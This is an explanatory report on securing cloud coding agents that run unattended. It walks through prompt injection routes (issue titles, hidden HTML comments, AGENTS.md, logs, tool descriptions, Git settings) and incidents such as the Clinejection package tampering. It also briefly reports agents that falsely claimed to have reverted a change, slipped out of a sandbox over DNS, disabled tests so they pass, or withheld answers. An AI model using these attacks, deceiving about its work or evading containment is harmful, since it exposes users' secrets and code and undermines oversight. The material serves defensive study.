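# Security of cloud-hosted coding agents that run without a human watching

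## How a cloud coding agent works and what can go wrong

A cloud coding agent is a language model that works on a copy of a software project on a rented machine, runs commands there, and returns its changes for people to accept or reject. Claude Code on the web (Anthropic), Codex cloud (OpenAI), Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) and Cursor's cloud agents all work this way. Often nobody is watching, for example when a developer describes a bug and goes home, or when a timer starts the job overnight. A run is *unattended* when no person approves actions as they happen. The safety of an unattended run depends on choices people made beforehand: what the machine can reach, which keys are on it, where the agent's changes can go, and who reads them before they take effect.

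The model only turns text into more text, so the software around it, called the *harness*, has to open files and run tests. The harness assembles the model's input, checks whether the rules allow each action the model outputs, and carries out the allowed ones. Together, the model and harness form a *coding agent*, which reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until a task is done.

The agent's commands run in a container or a virtual machine. A *container* is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. As of December 2026, Anthropic gives each session a fresh virtual machine, while commands in OpenAI's *Cloud environments* run in a container.

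### One overnight run

A hypothetical company keeps its billing code in a private repository, a store of a project's files and their history that only the company's staff can read. At two each night, a scheduled job looks for failing tests, tries to fix them, and proposes the fix to the team. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* lists nearly the same job as a suggested use. One night, a test of invoice totals fails because a new release of an outside library rounds currencies differently.

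A *cloud session* is one run of the agent on the provider's machine, from cloning (copying) the repository to handing back the changes. This one begins with a prompt that a developer saved weeks ago. The provider starts a machine and clones the repository onto it. Then a setup script, which the company wrote, installs the libraries that the billing code depends on. On Anthropic's service, the script runs before the agent launches and runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, so the libraries' code can run before the model receives any input. Both providers also save the resulting disk and reuse it, Anthropic for roughly seven days and OpenAI for up to 12 hours, so a bad package from one session can still be there in later ones.

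The loop starts when the harness sends the model the saved prompt, any instruction files from the repository, and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request, such as to run the test suite. The harness runs it and appends the output to the text so far, which is the only way the model receives new information during the session. The harness then sends the longer text back to the model, which outputs another request. Successive requests might be to open the file that computes totals, look at the library's release notes, change a line, and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a request, or when it reaches a limit. GitHub's agent has a hard limit of 59 minutes per session, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

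When the tests pass, the changes go onto a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main code, and the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that branch. In the morning a developer reads the changes and decides whether to merge them. Pushing or merging code usually also starts *continuous integration* (CI), the automated jobs that build and test it.

### What is safer than on a laptop, and what is not

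An agent on a laptop runs alongside the user's other programs and files. Anthropic also offers a local version of its scheduled tasks, which has direct access to the user's files and tools. Vendors compensate by restricting what the agent can do and having it ask for permission. In the local setup that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes, the operating system confines Codex, typically to the current project, and Codex stops to ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

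The cloud machine doesn't contain the developer's personal files, saved logins or other projects unless somebody puts them there. If the agent wipes the disk, the company loses the work from one night's run. This limit on the damage is the main security argument for moving agents off laptops.

It doesn't protect the code and access that come with the task, though. The private code is on the machine, and the session has some authority to push to the repository. In Anthropic's scheduled tasks, commits carry the user's GitHub name and Slack messages go out from the user's account. A new task also includes every outside service the user has connected, and the agent can both read from and write to those services, so Anthropic advises removing the ones a task doesn't need. Nobody is watching the screen who might notice an odd command. Anthropic's scheduled runs normally start in a mode where a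 second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval.

Some companies route cloud sessions to their own machines. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* makes clear that these companies are responsible for isolation.

### How a run starts with nobody present

A timer is only one of the ways. As of December 2026 the main ones are:

- **A schedule.** Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor all offer recurring runs, for example hourly or daily.
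- **A new issue or pull request.** An issue is a bug report or request in a project's tracker. GitHub can start a run each time someone opens one, opens a pull request, or pushes new commits to a pull request.
- **A failed test.** Anthropic's auto-fix feature watches a pull request, and when a CI check fails, the agent investigates and pushes a fix if one is clear.
- **A comment.** Auto-fix also reacts to reviewers' comments. Since August 2026 a comment containing a phrase chosen in advance can start a run on GitHub as well, under GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026).
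- **Another program.** A monitoring tool can send an alert to Anthropic's service and so start a run. Cursor's *Automations* adds messages from Slack and the issue tracker Linear.

A scheduled run opens with text from the person who set up the job, but most other triggers bring in text from someone else, who may also have decided when the run happens. To limit the risk, GitHub's automations ignore events from people without write access to the repository unless the person who sets up the automation opts in, and GitHub doesn't offer automations in public repositories. Anthropic wraps the text of an incoming alert in a block that labels it as untrusted data. A trigger can also bring in code. When a pull request starts one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks, the session may begin from that pull request's version of the code, which puts the contributor's scripts on the machine from the start.

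During auto-fix, Claude posts replies under the user's own GitHub name. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger other automation that listens for comments, including tools that deploy infrastructure.

### Network, credentials and returned work

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a small job, fixing a failing test, to set out a threat model, a statement of what can go wrong and whom to distrust. The agent needs a network connection to download packages and reach its model, but stolen data can leave over the same connection. The agent also needs credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens), and it can pass any credential it can read to a stranger. Finally, the agent has to send its finished work back to the team, and that route can carry changes to files that nobody checks, including the files that control what CI runs after the next push.

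The company can't remove any of these three, because the setup script needs the first to fetch the currency library and the fix can't reach the team without the other two. It can narrow each one, and how far depends on how much it trusts the agent. Ghosh assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine, including the agent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a milder threat model, in which the user's request is benign, the agent may err, overreach or be misled by hostile text, and an approver judges every command before its effects become permanent. That model suits a developer at a desk, but Ghosh's is the better planning assumption for a run at two in the morning, when an approver may be missing and any automatic substitute can be wrong.

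Existing security problems become more serious as agents work more independently. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, grades threats by the agent's level of autonomy. It scores the worst consequence of hostile text at 1 for the two lowest levels, 3 for the level where the agent itself runs commands, and 4 for the top two, where every threat can reach production, the live system that customers use. These scores reflect the surveyors' judgement rather than measurements. The jump from 1 to 3 is still plausible, because text that would only produce bad advice in a chat window can make a cloud agent run a command.

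### Three sources of harm

Text written by an outsider, malicious code that the agent installs, and the agent's own mistakes can all lead to a leaked key or a broken service. Distinguishing them matters because a defence against one may be useless against another.

Malicious code can compromise the machine even if the model refuses every suspicious request. Installing a package often runs scripts that its publisher wrote, and running the tests runs the package itself. If someone hijacked the currency library and published a malicious release, its code could run during setup with full control of the machine. Scripts and build files already in the project pose the same risk, and *Shall We Approve?* points out that they may do more than their names suggest.

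Coding agents can cause harm without an attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) documents 547 safety failures that arose during ordinary work. The researchers gathered 16,586 issues from the public trackers of coding models and tools, used three language models to narrow them to 789, and confirmed the failures by hand. They rated 326 as high or critical, and linked 170 to data loss and 101 to security breaches. Over 65% arose in bug fixing and in setup or configuration, which are typical tasks for an agent left to run overnight. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to only add code and not modify anything. The agent changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely reported that it had reverted the change.

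Complaints can't give a failure rate, because people don't file issues about runs that went well. Small failures probably go unreported too, which would inflate the share of severe ones. The complaints are also dated, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, well behind today's. The collection is still good evidence about the kinds of failure to expect. For instance, if the agent in the example can't fix the code, it may get the test to pass by disabling whatever the test was checking, and a filter for hostile text wouldn't catch this.

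*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) lists deliberate misconduct as a separate risk, in which the agent acts on bad intentions that nobody gave it. Ghosh cites a borderline case from a September 2026 OpenAI report. OpenAI had confined a research agent to a training sandbox, but the agent used DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to contact a chatbot outside. The network filter didn't cover that path. For whoever builds the sandbox, the agent's motive matters less than the gap, because closing the path would have stopped the agent either way.

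### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

*Prompt injection* is text written by an outsider that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction. In the overnight run, whoever writes the library's release notes could include a sentence asking any AI agent that reads it to do something extra. People often confuse this attack on the user with jailbreaking, in which the user tricks a model into saying what its maker forbids. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

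Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model has no separate slots for commands and data. It takes in a single run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted assistant whom a stranger can talk into using its privileges. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and advises designers to limit what the model can do.

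Harnesses label the model's input to show which parts come from the user, which from a tool such as a web page reader, and which from the model's own earlier reasoning. Models learn in training to give these sources different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. Researchers now have some evidence about why the labels fail.

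Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates which source the model attributes each token to. They trained it on identical passages inside different labels, so it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct labels and 83% with no labels. When the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The model was identifying the source by how the text sounded, not by its label. It likewise attributed text to the user when the text sounded like a user's request but carried a tool's label. A coding agent can encounter such text when it reads somebody's release notes.

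This confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the *attack success rate* (the share of checks that find the attack had its intended effect) rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

In the experiments, plain injections hidden in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on every model tested except the smallest open one, where they worked 26% of the time, so training against known attacks helps. But when the injected text imitated the model's own style of reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on these tests, but a lower success rate still wouldn't amount to the kind of boundary a database has between commands and data. Willison calls a 95% catch rate a failing grade in web security, since attackers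 can keep rephrasing, and a nightly job gives them another chance each time it runs.

### The three-part condition for data theft

If injection can't be ruled out, the next best thing is to make sure that a successful one has nothing to steal or nowhere to send it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" gives the condition. An attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The overnight run can easily have all three:

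| Condition | In the overnight run | Can the company remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | The billing code, plus any keys or customer records on the machine | Partly. The code has to be there; keys and real records often don't |
| Untrusted content | Release notes, issue text, error messages that quote outside input | Hardly. The agent needs some of it to find the fix |
| A way to send data out | Any open network connection, or a comment that outsiders can read | Mostly, once the libraries are in place |

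The last row is the most effective place to intervene. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness and reports that vendors usually fixed them by restricting how data could leave.

For coding agents, the condition slightly understates the risk because it covers only theft in which hostile text persuades the model. A poisoned package can read private data and send it out without involving the model, so private data and an open connection are enough. An agent can also leak a key without any untrusted content, by carelessly pasting it into a public comment. This is one more reason to start with outbound access, which matters for all three sources of harm.

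The condition also covers only theft. Without network access, the agent can still break the billing code or weaken a security check, and the damage takes effect when someone merges the branch. Theft can also become possible again if the branch changes the files that control CI, because the next CI job may then run the attacker's commands on a different machine with its own keys and network connection. By default, GitHub doesn't run these jobs on its agent's pull requests until a person with write access approves them.

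## Finding where hostile instructions can enter

Untrusted content is the hardest to remove of the three conditions for theft, so the company needs to know where such content can reach the overnight agent. Most entry points hold text that does nothing unless the model follows it. Others hold code that another program runs or settings that it applies, sometimes before the model receives any input.

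### Making the list

An auditor can find the entry points by following one run from start to finish and listing everything the machine loads. The list starts with the event that triggers the run. The auditor checks which parts of that event the harness copies into the prompt, since a title can carry an instruction as well as a body can. The list also includes the setup script's downloads, the files the harness reads automatically, and the output of every tool. Caches and saved disks belong on it too, because earlier runs may have changed them. For each item, the auditor finds out who can change it without a review and whether any program executes it.

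| Entry point | Who can write it | Does the model have to be fooled? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue titles, bodies and comments | In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | Yes |
| Pull requests | Any contributor | Yes for the title and description; no for scripts on the branch that the session runs |
| READMEs and comments in source code | The project's developers, anyone whose contribution they merged, and the publishers of its libraries | Yes |
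| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | The project's developers and contributors, plus anyone who can get an agent to edit the file | Yes, but the harness presents the text as instructions |
| Libraries and their install scripts | The publisher, or whoever steals the publisher's token | No |
| Logs, error messages and web pages | Anyone whose input a service records, or who runs the page | Yes |
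| Plugins and connected tools | The plugin's maker | Yes for a tool's description; no for the plugin's own code |
| The harness's settings files | Anyone whose branch or folder the session opens | Often no |
| Git configuration | Whoever prepared the folder, or code from an earlier run | No |
| Caches and saved disks | Any earlier job with write access | No |

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists the agent's memory, which can include notes carried from one session to the next. In a nightly job, a note left by one bad session could mislead the agent in every later session.

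The account that posts a text doesn't always belong to the person who wrote it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small game bot that files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent then implements. One request for a new command included hidden instructions to give the requester a million points and keep this secret during review. Allowing only trusted accounts to start the agent might not have helped, because the bot posted the issue. A private repository has the same problem when support staff paste in a customer's message.

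### From an issue title to a tampered package

The best-documented real attack involves Cline, an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editors. On 21 December 2025, the Cline team set up a second agent, built on Claude Code, to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue. The harness pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

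In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) reports testing the flaw on his own copy of the repository. A title that posed as a tool error led Claude Opus 4.5 to install a package every time he tried. The package's install script could then run any code its author chose, and the model had no chance to inspect it.

The sorting job could read the code but not change it, and the only secret directly exposed to it was the key for the model. But GitHub lets jobs on a project's main branch share a cache of saved files, and Cline's nightly release job loaded its libraries from that cache. Code in the sorting job could therefore plant files that the release job would later run with access to the keys for publishing Cline.

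Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no response, and published it on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes what followed. The team removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages. On 17 February somebody used the token it should have deleted to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, to the user's machine. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

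Someone tampered with the package, but the link to a hostile issue title is an inference. Khan found signs of poisoned caches in release jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker used it.

Cline has since removed the agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It promises that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Cline writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A model better at detecting prompt injection might have recognized the tool error as fake. Removing the shell would also have blocked this route, and the team could have checked that in advance.

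### Hostile text in issues and comments

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, dating from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for hostile instructions inside HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but an agent usually receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 39 of them were in issues.

Nineteen of the attacks targeted projects from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's configuration first. The most common goal was to steal keys or other secrets, which 19 attacks attempted. Eight attacks tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example with a fake note that an issue had already passed review.

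The census counts attempts and doesn't show whether any worked. Some probably came from security researchers, since six tried to send data to services that researchers use to prove that an attack ran. The search covered only hidden text, so the true number is higher.

A maintainer who reads such an issue in a browser sees an ordinary bug report, so anyone checking an issue by hand should open its raw text. Closing the issue doesn't help, because agents can still read the text. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and an overnight agent that searches old issues for a similar bug could find one.

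Hostile instructions are hard to filter out. When Nakibly and Babo searched for suspicious phrases, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing security. Removing all HTML comments would stop the attacks they found but also break legitimate uses. Two thirds of the hidden text aimed at AI consisted of projects' messages to their own agents, such as a note that an agent is already working on an issue. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, which would remove only outsiders' hidden text.

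Hostile instructions can also enter through imitations of these internal messages, which anyone who can comment can post. Forty-seven of the real messages recorded an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a real message, but an agent that acts on such a message should first check who posted it.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that they could use comments to hijack three agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names them as Copilot Agent from GitHub, Gemini CLI Action from Google, and Claude Code Security Review from Anthropic. They shared the same weakness, according to Guan's account, copied in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Each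 agent read outsiders' pull requests and issues as part of its task, in a job that held the repository's keys.

Guan called the attack "Comment and Control" because the stolen keys could also leave through GitHub. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists a pull request comment, an issue comment and a commit as ways out. These jobs need access to GitHub, so a network filter that allows it wouldn't stop the keys from leaving this way. Keeping secrets out of any job that an outsider can start is a more dependable fix. According to VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, all three vendors paid bounties but published no advisories. A team running an old version may therefore never have heard that it was at risk.

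### Hostile text in logs and tool descriptions

Logs often contain text written by outsiders. When a web firewall blocks a malicious request, it records the request word for word, so an agent that later reviews the log also reads any instructions the attacker put in it. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) reports that this technique, called GhostJacking, worked against Claude Code 90% of the time in a vendor-recommended configuration. An error message in the overnight run could also carry hostile instructions if it includes a customer's input.

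Connected tools bring in text even when the agent doesn't use them, because the harness puts a description of each tool, written by the tool's maker, in the model's input. *QueryIPI* (2025) automated the search for malicious descriptions that work whatever the user asks for. In simulations of five coding agents, including Cursor and Copilot, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the search used two sample user requests and 87% when it used eight. The descriptions also worked on the real products at the time. The company can reduce this risk by disconnecting tools that the job doesn't need.

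### One issue against three agents

In August 2026 Elad Meged, a researcher at the security firm Novee, showed that an attacker could use a single GitHub issue to attack agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through different weaknesses. According to Ben Arent's notes on his conference talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, he chose companies that build agents so that nobody could claim ignorance. Adversa AI reports that he attacked the GitHub Actions configurations that the vendors themselves publish, and that the attacker's code ran in all three cases.

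PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* gives the details:

- **Codex** worked in two passes. In the first, it wrote text from the hostile issue into AGENTS.md. In the second, the harness loaded that file as authoritative instructions.
- **Claude Code** could fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without asking. The attack used this approved address to carry data out. Versions before 2.1.163 have the flaw.
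- **Gemini CLI** loaded a settings file that could run commands on the CI machine before the sandbox started. The flaw affects versions before 0.39.1, and versions of its GitHub Action before 0.1.22.

The updates deal with two of these flaws. The Codex case stems from the workflow and can arise wherever one session's output becomes the next session's instructions. If somebody merged a branch that changes AGENTS.md, it would affect every later run of the company's nightly job, so that file needs at least as careful a review as the code. So do skill files, which package instructions for a particular kind of task. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one malicious command run by an agent could leak a company's credentials or delete its production databases.

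### Files that act without the model

Git, the program that tracks a project's history, can run an attacker's command before the model reads anything. Each copy of a project has a settings file, .git/config, whose core.fsmonitor setting can name a command for Git to run during a routine check of the project's files. A coding agent may trigger this check just by opening the project.

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) explains that the command ran before any user prompt, outside the agent's sandbox, and with the developer's full privileges. Four of the eight had no patch at the time. Grith, a security vendor, then tested two defences. A widely cited Git safeguard from 2022 failed to stop the command, but it was stopped by blanking the setting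 every time the agent calls Git, as Claude Code now does.

Cloud sessions are less exposed than laptops to a hostile .git/config, because an ordinary clone doesn't copy that file from the source repository. The file can still be hostile if the project arrives as an archive or a copied folder, or if the provider restores a saved disk on which a malicious package has changed it.

In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, presented another demonstration, in which the repository contained nothing malicious. Digital Citizen's *Researchers Show How AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Running Malware* describes the stages. The setup instructions look familiar, but one step is designed to fail. The agent tries to fix the error and runs a follow-up command that looks like normal configuration. That command fetches the harmful code from elsewhere, and the attacker gains control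 of the machine.

The model reads the instructions here, but they look like routine troubleshooting. Scanning the repository beforehand wouldn't find the harmful code either. The company wants an unattended agent to keep going after an error, so the practical defence is to limit what the machine can download and what an intruder would find on it.

Vendors don't always treat such gaps as flaws. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that once a user marks a folder as trusted, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep trusting it after its files change. Mindgard reported this in February 2026, and all three vendors closed the reports as not a bug. *Takedown* (2025) reported 15 security issues in coding agents. Vendors fixed two, which were also listed in the public catalogue of known flaws, and classed some others as intended behaviour. Because vendors may never patch such gaps,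 whoever sets up an agent should find out what the harness trusts by default.

### How often injections succeed

Published success rates for attacks on coding agents in 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, depending on who wrote the attacks, which model they targeted and what the harness allowed. For instance, Zhu and colleagues measured 95.6% with approval prompts switched off.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested how Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop handled malicious issues when running on GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The hostile instructions covered four categories of attack and reached the agent by six routes, which Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* lists as the issue itself, its comments, PDFs, websites, source files and image metadata. Of the malicious issues, 66.5% got past every safeguard. Codex Desktop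 had the highest rate, 79.2%, according to Daniel Vaughan's blog post on the benchmark, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026).

The test was large but not very varied. Daniel Vaughan counts 4,176 runs, all derived from six original issues in two Python projects. The test is also hard for the model, because the user has asked the agent to resolve the issue, which gives the agent good reason to follow the instructions in it.

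*AutoRedClaw* (2026) found lower success rates in 30 cases where the hostile instruction was in an email, a file or a web page. Attacks succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code. That gap is about two attacks, which is too small to rank the products.

For current models, the best evidence is a replay of the 43 real attacks Nakibly and Babo collected. They gave each attack to five models set up as the kind of agent the attacker had in mind. The tools were fake, so the researchers could record which actions a model requested without carrying them out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra followed none of the injected instructions. The smaller and faster GPT-5.6 Luna followed those in eight attacks, or 19%. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, it followed none.

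Seven of Luna's eight failures came when it acted as an agent that sorts issues. This is a concern because projects tend to choose small, cheap models for an agent that runs on every new issue. A company that uses the strongest model for its nightly fixes may still use a weaker one to read everything that strangers post.

The zeros are encouraging, but they probably make the models look safer than they are. Each model gave only one response, so an attack that needed several steps had to succeed on the first. Most of the attacks were also cruder than those researchers devise, and nobody had tuned them to these models. Even without these limits, zero out of 43 could still occur with a true success rate of several per cent.

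Benchmarks that report attack success rates also need to measure whether the agent did its job, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack. Sinha's *CodeIPI* (2026), a benchmark in the UK government's collection of AI tests, pairs a real bug-fixing task with hostile text in an issue, a code comment or a README. It separately scores whether the agent resists the attack, detects it and completes the task. According to Zhu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, RepoGuardBench, which tests two harnesses with hostile repository and instruction files, also measures both attack success and task completion. *Trojan Horse* (2026) builds its tests from working open-source projects and gives the agent ordinary tasks that never mention the planted text, which is close to what an overnight agent would face.

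In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided all 43 attacks but returned no answer in 22 of the runs. In six runs, it returned no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. When nobody is watching, a refusal can mean that the night's work doesn't get done. An outsider could also exploit this by planting text meant only to make the agent stop.

A low success rate offers less protection when the attacker can easily open another issue and try again. One attacker in the census filed the same request twice, the second time with disguised characters to get past filters. Attackers can also test in private first. Khan tried his issue title on a copy of Cline's repository with his own key, and a criminal could do the same until some wording worked, then post it once. Because the attacker needs only one wording that works, a benchmark's average over many wordings is limited reassurance.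 The company should therefore take a low rate to mean that attacks will require more effort, and plan for one to succeed.

### Better models or firmer limits

Security researchers disagree about whether better training can solve prompt injection or only containment can, meaning limits that hold whatever the model does. Supporters of training can point to progress. Four of five recent models resisted every real attack in the replay. In IssueTrojanBench, the models themselves made nearly all the refusals, and the software around them added little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also blocked high-impact actions selectively, which suggests that a model can learn to weigh consequences.

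Some attacks also need nothing beyond what the agent's job requires. The agent that added the hidden million-point award had been asked to change the code, and an agent that issues a forged verdict has been asked to apply labels. A sandbox can't distinguish these actions from legitimate work because the difference lies in what the user wanted, but a model might notice it.

One reason to contain the agent is that some files act without the model, so training the model makes no difference to them. Another is the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured. A model that judges who is speaking by how the text sounds will sometimes mistake a stranger for its user.

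Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, add that a model may have nothing suspicious to notice. In one of their examples, a tool that checks configuration files writes a report containing passwords, and another tool sends the report to an outside address. Each tool is harmless alone, and the request can read like routine work. Three of Google's Gemini Flash models carried out such chains in 72.9% to 84.5% of trials, while five scanners that inspect tools one at a time detected none of them. Shah and Kathrotia then had the operating system restrict which files and addresses each tool could reach, and tracked where secret data went. These measures cut the attack success rate to 0.8% or less, and the agent still solved 98% of ordinary development tasks. They tested their own defence on their own benchmark, so attackers who study the defence may do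 better.

*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a design between the two positions. One agent reads the outsider's issue and can pass a hint to a second agent, which writes the fix without seeing the issue. This gives an attacker less opportunity to influence the second agent, and it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. An attack is still possible because the hint may include some of the hostile instructions, and the second agent still reads the repository, which may also contain hostile text.

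Containment should come first for an agent that runs unattended. It covers attacks through install scripts and Git settings as well as hostile text, and the company can test it before the agent's first run. Training then reduces how often attacks reach the containment limits. Training matters most when an outsider asks for a harmful change to code the agent is allowed to edit, because containment can't help there.

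## Replacing the human who used to approve each action

When a coding agent runs on a laptop, its harness usually pauses before a risky action, shows the developer the exact command or edit, and carries it out only if the developer agrees. When the agent runs overnight, nobody is there to approve its actions, so the company has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, or have software decide during the run.

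### How much an approval prompt protects

The developer who sees an approval prompt usually knows what the task is for. Someone on the billing team would know that fixing a rounding test doesn't require deleting a database table, however plausible the agent's explanation. The developer can also reject the action before it does any damage, while a review of the pull request comes too late to stop what the agent did over the network or through connected tools.

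All this depends on the developer reading the prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

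Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing at stake because they were working on a practice project, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic alternative. Developers guarding their own work may do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

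Developers also turn off approval prompts. In June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives, so in practice they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where one settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

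One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The operating system confines each command, and anything the command starts, to chosen folders and hosts, so the harness needs to ask only when an action would go beyond them. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one that can change any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. The 84% figure measures interruptions rather than harm, but a developer who sees fewer prompts has more reason to read each one.

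### What auto-approve gives away

*Auto-approve* is a mode in which the harness carries out some or all actions without asking for confirmation. The risk depends on what else limits the agent. One Codex setting turns off only the prompts. The sandbox stays in place, and any action that would reach outside it fails because the agent can't ask for more access. Another setting, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the prompts and the sandbox, so the agent can do whatever its account can do.

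OpenAI accepts running Codex without its own sandbox if the company using it has chosen the surrounding container as the security boundary. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Anyone judging an unattended setup therefore needs to know which limits remain once approval prompts are off.

Codex can also refuse chosen kinds of request automatically while still asking about others. Automatic refusal is often a better replacement for a prompt than automatic approval, since it usually does no more harm than leaving a job unfinished. But someone has to work out the agent's legitimate needs first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for this reason, because each new capability needs configuring.

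### Fixed rules and their defaults

Zhu and colleagues surveyed the security mechanisms built into 40 harnesses, 27 of them open-source, as they stood at the end of August 2026. They sorted what they found into ten types. Several of these can do part of the absent developer's job:

- A command allowlist names the commands that may run, and a denylist names those that may not. In some harnesses a command missing from the allowlist triggers a prompt, so an unattended run needs a setting that refuses it.
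- Path limits restrict which files the agent can read or write. Codex's usual limit covers writing only, so the agent can still read most files on the machine. Codex also keeps a project's Git folder and its own settings folder read-only, which makes it harder for the agent to plant the hostile Git settings described earlier.
- Read-only mode stops the agent from saving changes.
- Project trust decides whether the harness loads the settings, instructions and programs that come with a repository.
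- Tool permissions decide which connected tools the agent can call, and with what confirmation.

The remaining types are network isolation, filters for injected instructions, audit logs, and auto-approve. Zhu and colleagues classify auto-approve as a risk because it removes a barrier.

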